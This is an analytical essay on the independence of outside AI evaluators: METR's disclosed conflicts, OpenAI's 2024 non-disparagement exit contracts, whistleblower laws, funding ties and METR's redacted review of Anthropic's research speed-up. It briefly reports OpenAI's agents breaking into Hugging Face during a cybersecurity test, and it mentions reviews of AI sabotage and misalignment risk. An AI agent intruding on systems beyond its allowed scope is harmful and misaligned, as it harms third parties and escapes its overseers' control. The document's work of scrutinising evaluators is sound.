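Most of the documented conflicts of interest among outside reviewers concern jobs and relationships, and most involve METR. METR says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Much of what critics know about its conflicts comes from those disclosures, so an evaluator that disclosed less might appear to have fewer conflicts.

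METR disclosed that one of the people who worked on its November assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job. METR published the assessment, with much of its evidence redacted, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, noticed that the accompanying checklist nevertheless recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the question, which comes from the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines, is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and this doesn't cover job talks. METR disclosed more than the checklist required, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks.

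The same question doesn't cover jobs that have just ended. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited on METR's spring 2026 study of internal models at four developers, including OpenAI. That study's checklist doesn't include his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is a listed contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce that tested the same model's behaviour around mental health. The earlier work doesn't show that the later findings were slanted in either case, but it is still useful for readers to know about. Much of it was already public, so declaring it would have taken almost no effort.

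The case that drew the most political attention began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated, and Curi reported in September that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

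The answer about timing matters because it means the investigator's spouse was not on the board of the company's foundation during the investigation. Some sceptics will also want to know when discussions about the seat began, since a prospective appointment can influence a household in the same way as a prospective job. There is no public evidence that it did so here. The answer about funding is relevant to METR's independence as an institution, but not to any conflict of interest arising from the marriage.

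METR's broadest disclosure covers its staff's social ties to developers' employees, some of whom share its office at a research centre called Constellation. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

The comparison is partly fair. Reviewers can also have an indirect financial interest through their friends. A METR reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares may have several friends who do, and after the listing those friends can see how a harsh report affected the value of their shares. However, an accountant applies settled standards that thousands of other accountants understand, so an audit firm can replace a conflicted partner within days. METR has far fewer people to choose from and works in a field without settled standards.

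### How far the small field excuses these ties

AI companies and safety officials responded to such criticism in general terms, telling Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating what models can do. Some White House officials and AI executives still regarded the existing evaluation groups as too close to the leading companies.

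The reply is largely right about past employment, because so much of the necessary knowledge is inside the companies. Excluding all former insiders would rule out people such as Joe Benton. Someone who gives up a developer's pay to hold AI companies to account may well be a tougher critic than someone who has never worked in the industry. Friendships from those years are also unavoidable, unless evaluators ask new recruits to end them.

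The reply is weaker for ties that an evaluator could avoid without losing any expertise. METR chose its office, and with its recent funding it could presumably afford another. Researchers would miss informal conversations with people at the frontier, from which they learn a good deal, but that doesn't make the current office necessary. A reviewer in job talks with a developer could usually postpone the talks until the review is over, or let a colleague do the review. On a team of METR's size, though, the colleague might be less qualified, and for some questions there may be no replacement.

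The argument also depends on the subject. An evaluator checking a claim about biological weapons or hacking can recruit from older professions, so it has less excuse for relying on a developer's recent employees or their friends. For claims about misalignment and automated AI research, it may have to choose between a reviewer with ties to the developer and one who can't understand the evidence.

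## Exit contracts and the 2024 non-disparagement controversy

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI stood to lose their vested equity unless they signed a non-disparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticising the company. They also had to promise not to reveal the clause. OpenAI has since dropped these terms, but they remain the clearest known case of a frontier developer using contracts to silence informed critics. Some of the people who may have signed went on to work in AI evaluation or policy.

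### How the terms worked

A separate holding company managed the share-like units that OpenAI's staff received. Vox obtained that company's incorporation documents. Under one clause, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Other clauses gave OpenAI complete discretion to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could sell units in a tender offer.

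A general release is usually a promise not to sue a former employer, and companies often pay severance in exchange. OpenAI's release also contained the ban on criticism, and employees who signed it received only equity they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon after the terms became public, quotes the main clauses. Signers promised to keep the agreement "completely confidential" and to avoid disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement would owe OpenAI for all resulting damage, without limit, so a single critical blog post could in theory have bankrupted its author.

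Readers of the contract disagreed about how much it forbade. Besides disparagement, it banned interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. According to the post, this covered almost anything that might lower the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought the ban was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who had also signed, had assumed that the non-disparagement clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Later legal advice suggested that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

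Departing employees had little time to get such advice. In two cases that Vox examined, employees had seven days to sign the papers, although the holding company's documents allowed 60. When one asked for another week to review them, OpenAI insisted on a signature within the seven days. The other asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel the units and instead wrote that people who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers. That would have left the units almost worthless for years, while the company could still truthfully say it had taken nothing back. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

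### Kokotajlo's refusal and the events of May 2024

Most departing employees seem to have signed the exit contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He guessed that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still couldn't say everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

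The terms became public on 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another leader of its safety research, Jan Leike, resigned. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported that she had seen the exit agreement and that even admitting it existed would breach it. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy.

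On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. At first the company offered no remedy beyond an invitation to contact Altman privately, as the blogger Zvi complained in *OpenAI*.

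Piper published the documents in a second report on 22 May. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, including the clauses on cancelling equity, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated in plain language that a departing employee had to sign the release within 60 days to keep vested units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the release.

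Altman may have signed the long legal document without reading every clause, so his denial could be true. It is harder to believe that OpenAI's leadership as a whole was unaware, because the condition was so plain in Kwon's letter. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI didn't directly answer. The threat to departing employees was the same whichever executives knew about it.

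OpenAI told its former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". If OpenAI did not cancel any vested units, Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had good reason to think he was giving it up when he refused to sign.

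### What the release left open

The exception covered agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Piper wrote in the discussion under the *Canaries* post that these included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Hilton made a similar guess. If they were right, the release did not cover some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

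The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI did not leave out prominent safety researchers when it released former employees from their non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, and some observers suspected it of excluding those researchers. Piper had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They shared no obvious trait that OpenAI could have used to select them, and nobody had told her, even anonymously, that they were still bound. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get the release email, but they could get a release by asking.

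The emails varied. Some said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes's released her only from the bans on disparagement and on solicitation, which usually means recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients. She was unsure of the email's legal status because the original contract required both parties to sign any change. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 noticed that their email allowed them to criticise the company but not to mention the old ban, so they couldn't tell anyone that it had ended. They asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it, but a less persistent person might have said nothing.

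OpenAI also kept control over who could sell. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. It did not promise to include people who criticised it, and Piper urged it to make that promise. Former staff did take part in the August 2026 sale, so there is no sign of a general exclusion, but anyone who still holds units depends on being invited to the next one. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, who was "just sort of stressing" about his locked-up equity, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho didn't describe any threat, but someone in his position has little reason to annoy the company.

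### Silence that outsiders could not interpret

A non-disparagement clause silences critics, and keeping it secret also misleads everyone else. Suppose 100 people leave a developer, 40 of them have a serious criticism, and 20 of those would normally publish it. If all 100 sign a secret agreement not to criticize the company, the public hears from none of them, and an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will take the silence of 100 well-informed people as evidence that the company is well run. If the agreement then leaks, the outsider can no longer learn much from anyone's silence, including that of people who never signed or who were happy with the company.

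When Leike left OpenAI, his first public message was only "I resigned", and people speculated for several days about what it meant. He then explained that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Until he did, an outsider could not have told whether he had no complaint, hadn't decided what to say, or wasn't allowed to speak.

The *Canaries* post counted more than 500 former OpenAI employees who might have signed non-disparagement agreements. When it appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release from these agreements. Its list included senior people at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at the evaluator Apollo Research. Chris Painter of METR and Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute were on the list at first, but both then said they had never signed.

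Barnes, the founder of METR, one of the main outside evaluators, had been under a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work, and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. But she thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted developers to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. So the agreement could influence a conscientious person who no longer held equity, even if no court would have enforced it.

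Hilton thought critics were exaggerating the clause's effect. He argued that evaluators and officials rarely need to disparage a company in their work and usually avoid it so as not to seem partisan. He added that some might not have noticed the clause when they signed, and that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued. This is a reasonable defence of the individuals, and nobody has shown that the clause changed a particular evaluation. But another participant pointed out that an evaluation could count as disparagement if it rated OpenAI much worse than its competitors. Even if an evaluator truthfully said the clause had no influence, a sensible outsider couldn't rely on that assurance. The secrecy made this worse because it stopped honest evaluators from declaring the conflict.

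The post's title and proposed remedy borrow from the "warrant canary", a statement some websites publish saying that they have never received a secret government demand for user data. They delete it if one arrives. The post asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, so that the silence of the rest would stand out. This helps only if most of those free to speak do so. According to Piper, the overwhelming majority of those who received the email made no immediate public comment. Hilton suggested several innocent reasons, such as not wanting to be associated with a controversy.

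### The right-to-warn letter and the complaint to the regulator

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. All four signers still at OpenAI withheld their names.

The letter asked developers for four commitments. The first was not to ban criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. The second was to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to let staff raise concerns openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risk public after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should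 use it first.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how little the group alleged. In the accompanying newspaper article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might explain why they alleged so little. The signers may instead have had little more to reveal, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

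OpenAI's contracts also raised a legal problem, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. Anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC and, in a letter of 1 July 2024, urged it to enforce those rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News reported that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC.

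The complaint prompted questions from Congress. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. Five other senators also asked about the employee agreements. These questions were about whether staff could talk to the government, but an employee who wants other scientists to check a claim about a model needs to be able to talk to far more people.

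### Clauses at other developers, and non-competes

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online discussion that the company had also routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. A severance clause is much milder than OpenAI's was, because an employee who refuses it gives up only an extra payment. Someone who has just lost a job and needs the money may still agree not to criticize the company.

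A more recent departure suggests that people who leave Anthropic can criticise it in public. Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 after four months, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which is a real sacrifice, but Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned. Coxon also told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and one of Anthropic's main rivals. His warning was about the whole industry, though, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so this stake doesn't discredit it.

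A non-compete bars someone from working for a rival or starting one. OpenAI's release mentioned non-competition and non-solicitation duties alongside the ban on criticism and attached the same unlimited liability to all of them. The non-competition duty probably had little force in California, where OpenAI is based, because state law voids most such terms. An ordinary non-compete also restricts moves between developers more than moves to an evaluator, which doesn't sell models.

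Non-solicitation clauses may matter more to independent reviewers. A ban on recruiting former colleagues could have stopped METR's founder from hiring people she knew to be competent. Such terms are common in the industry, but they usually expire. A former OpenAI employee who commented on the *Canaries* post had a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and called it "way more normal".

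### What whistleblower laws protect

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no violation of the law. Sayidali and colleagues cite the example of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them, because the warning might not have described any violation.

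California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further, but it protects safety disclosures only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator, or an engineer on another team who notices a problem, may therefore not be covered.

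The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. A disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a disclosure that a company had skipped this work would probably qualify. It is less clear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco.

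Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill. As of early June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

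The bill's protections had a better chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to it with nearly identical protections that also covered contractors. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee.

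Other federal proposals could weaken the protection that already exists in the states. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, contains a whistleblower section but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups had already opposed any such override in a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published. For an employee in California, the result would depend on whether the new federal protection was broader than the state protection it replaced. The standard in Grassley's bill would be broader, because it sets no minimum number of deaths.

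Even Grassley's original bill might not help the people who check developers from outside. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models. The defence amendment's coverage of contractors would help some of them, but it might not help an evaluator like METR, which takes no funding from developers and works with them under access agreements. The bill protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities, but a counter-expert's main job is to argue in public. AIWI (2026), which works on protecting AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

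### What still keeps people quiet in late 2026

Confidentiality agreements now restrict former OpenAI employees more than non-disparagement clauses do. Barnes already thought in 2024 that confidentiality was one of the biggest obstacles to criticism of developers, because it barred people from disclosing anything they had learned inside the company. The non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

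Much of this secrecy is legitimate, for the same commercial and security reasons that justify some redactions in risk reports, but the contracts cover much more. William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, separates trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as information that would help another organisation copy a system and take away the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is anything about the company that isn't public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no advantage.

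Suppose a model scored low on a weapons test because it refused many of the questions, and a former employee remembers colleagues warning about this. Under a broad confidentiality agreement, the former employee can write publicly that refusals sometimes distort scores, but not that they distorted this one. Only the second claim would change anyone's mind, and revealing it wouldn't help a competitor build anything. A narrower agreement could allow that disclosure and still protect the model's design.

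Developers can also discourage criticism without any contract. Barnes listed some of the ways, including being less keen to collaborate on research and making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Fear of dismissal also affects current employees, and someone who loses their job after a dispute may never be able to prove why. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

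Some researchers also choose to keep quiet because they want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. For those who want to object, Barnes liked an idea she attributed to Paul Christiano. A developer would mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability threshold until particular safeguards were in place. Employees could then add anonymous caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to the commitment. Staff could dispute a false claim without revealing their evidence, although readers would have to decide how far to trust an anonymous objection.

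## Reviewers who depend on the developer for money, credits and access

An evaluation organisation can depend on a developer even if none of its staff own shares in the company or want a job there. It needs models to test, computing power to run them on, and money for salaries. A developer may supply all of these, and can stop supplying them. METR accepts free model usage but no cash, while Apollo Research charges developers a market fee. Accenture has a far larger partnership with Anthropic. A developer could withhold something different from each of them, but it always controls access to its unreleased models, which an evaluator can't get anywhere else.

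### Free tokens at METR

Developers usually charge for the use of their models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it tokens and access.

In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) explained that its staff were used to heavy usage and that spending had no natural ceiling because METR wasn't paying. The theft gives some idea of how generous the allowance was, since usage on that scale could go unnoticed, but the $600,000 measures the thieves' usage, not METR's own.

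A sceptic can reasonably count these tokens as payment. If METR would otherwise have had to buy them, the gift leaves it with more money for salaries, as a cash donation would. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so some of them cover ordinary running costs. The argument is weaker for tokens used to test the donor's own model, because the test requires them, just as a restaurant inspection requires food samples. Some uses fall in between, such as METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which the company supplied free tokens that METR mostly used to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

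METR could probably survive without the gift. The stolen credits were worth less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported for the six months to August, so it could afford to buy a lot of usage at the public price. But it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, or to a version without safeguards, at any price. A developer could therefore put much more pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw that access than by threatening to withdraw free tokens.

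### Market fees at Apollo Research

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo presents this as a way to build a working evaluation industry, modelled on larger and older ones, in which evaluators earn a fair return. It acknowledges that other ways of funding evaluations may become promising once the field matures.

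Apollo has four rules to limit the resulting conflicts. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of its work. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't top up a modest fee with a large gift. Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to withdraw from Apollo's evaluation of that company. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

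These rules are sensible, but a developer can still pay Apollo's full fee for a harsh report, as the contract requires, and hire someone else next time. An accountancy firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one. An evaluator of frontier models might have only five. If they all paid the same amount, losing one over a harsh report would cost the evaluator a fifth of its income, and the other four would have seen the report too.

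Charging has advantages over accepting free tokens, though. Fees appear in an evaluator's accounts, so an outsider could at least ask what share of its income comes from one developer, whereas free tokens aren't invoiced. Apollo's published rules don't limit that share. Fees also let an evaluator hire as demand grows, without waiting for a donor. But METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising, which a firm with customers to satisfy may find harder.

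### Accenture, Goodfire and the larger contracts

Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on its partnership with Accenture. If it spreads this evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best-funded six months. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which Anthropic says includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

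*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay for the work directly but would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which is yet available as a source of funding for this purpose. Four weeks after announcing the partnership, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators, under which they should not depend financially or operationally on the company they are evaluating. The same announcement names Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators.

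Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on which part of the company is considered. The parent company has many other clients and could lose this contract without much harm, which makes it less vulnerable than a small nonprofit or a start-up. But the people who build a large evaluation practice around a single customer will also write the reports, and they may have little other work if that customer leaves.

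Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that it already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would not want to lose this business, which gives Accenture some bargaining power that METR lacks. Being a customer also gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic's products to arrive on time and have a good reputation. Because each company wants to keep the other happy, they are unlikely to fall out over a contract, but this doesn't show that either would publish something damaging about the other.

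OpenAI took on embedded assessors of its own in November 2026. They include Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had invested in it. OpenAI's defenders can cite that investment to question Goodfire's criticism, and critics can cite it if Goodfire later reviews Anthropic. Apollo's rule on investments covers only money from the company under review, so it would stop a firm in Goodfire's position from evaluating Anthropic but not OpenAI. OpenAI's hold over Goodfire comes from the access it grants, as with any other assessor, and not from the investment.

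### Why a harsh report may cost the next one

An evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine next year's models, and the developer can refuse without giving a reason. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may therefore not be invited back. This risk affects METR as much as Apollo or Accenture, because it doesn't depend on who pays for the evaluation.

METR has been unusually frank about how depending on developers affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists concessions it made in its spring pilot with four developers. Any company could leave the pilot silently any time before it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious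 comparisons between the companies. METR attributed the option to leave silently and some of its smaller decisions to its need for strong working relationships with developers, though it stood by its conclusions.

The least serious of these concessions is leaving out a claim that is weak and beside the point, which is ordinary editing provided METR would have treated a weak flattering claim the same way. Avoiding comparisons is more serious, because a regulator would want to know which company has the worst monitoring, and fear of coming last is one of the few pressures a voluntary review can exert. Letting a company withdraw silently is worse still, because four companies appear in the report and a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs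 the evaluation.

The best evidence against this worry is that METR got deeper access to Anthropic after criticising it. In May 2026 METR published its finding that the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research was inadequate. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them, but METR still published the original review and recommended that people read the original. Three months later METR's staff were working at Anthropic with much deeper access than before.

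So Anthropic, at least, invited METR back after a critical review. It is hard to say how far this applies to other developers, because those most likely to punish a critic may never have invited one. METR had also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, which made the criticism easier to accept, and Anthropic has staked more of its reputation on outside review than most developers have.

Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors, so a company that drops a harsh evaluator will need another. This should make METR harder to drop while qualified evaluators are scarce. But each company can still choose its own auditor, and it will have more to choose from as firms the size of Accenture enter the field. The greater danger then is that a developer will pick whichever auditor gives it the least trouble, rather than shut everyone out.

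### How METR's terms have changed

METR's first work on frontier models gave it no right to tell the public anything. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later asked people not to call this work auditing. All of it was done under non-disclosure agreements, and nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. The access was also poor. According to OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further) and never had the final version.

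By October 2025 METR could publish a review of evidence that the public couldn't see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts so that METR could compare them, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) commented on each of five redactions separately. Separate comments are more useful to a reader than an overall verdict, because a company could have good reasons for four redactions and a bad one for the fifth.

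Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, but in the spring pilot the four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent all four a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

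On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, METR published a review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work before the new arrangement. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic reviewed the draft and made no redactions, and they didn't change any of their conclusions during that review. They expected different terms in future.

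That is reassuring about this review, but it can't show that vetoes are harmless, because the public sees only the reviews that the company let through. A veto can also influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they are writing.

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto and can redact only within agreed categories. This is a large improvement on the GPT-4 pilot of less than four years earlier. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so METR has gained much more control over what it publishes than over whether its access will continue next year.

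### What METR could see and say in November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most revealing test of such terms so far, though METR did most of the work before the October arrangement began. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The six-member team with employee-like access started only in mid-October.

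METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and saw internal data on headcount and AI usage. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what else it received. The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR called the access unprecedented.

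Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR worked from the company's records and what staff told it. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence METR could collect and what it could publish.

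Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can follow part of the argument. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Access mattered here because, as Mowshowitz points out, one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress could explain the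 scores for public models alone, but is a much less plausible explanation once the scores for internal models are included.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". METR published this even though it was unwelcome to the company that had just given it access.

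The rest of the argument is mostly missing, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The weaker evidence that remains includes informal polls, where staff voted with emoji and the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

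METR did have the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made any redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The right to disclose is valuable because, without it, readers might have taken the benchmark analysis for METR's whole case and judged the conclusion by that. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that a stronger case lies behind the redactions. He would have liked fewer of them but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all.

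Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a company that wants the industry to slow down has grounds beyond its own profits for not publishing instructions for going faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and an outsider can't tell how many it would have made for safety alone. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

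Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that this is a particular problem for AI. People can accept an expert's verdict without seeing the evidence when the expert is applying settled methods, but the study of AI risk has none yet. She said the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

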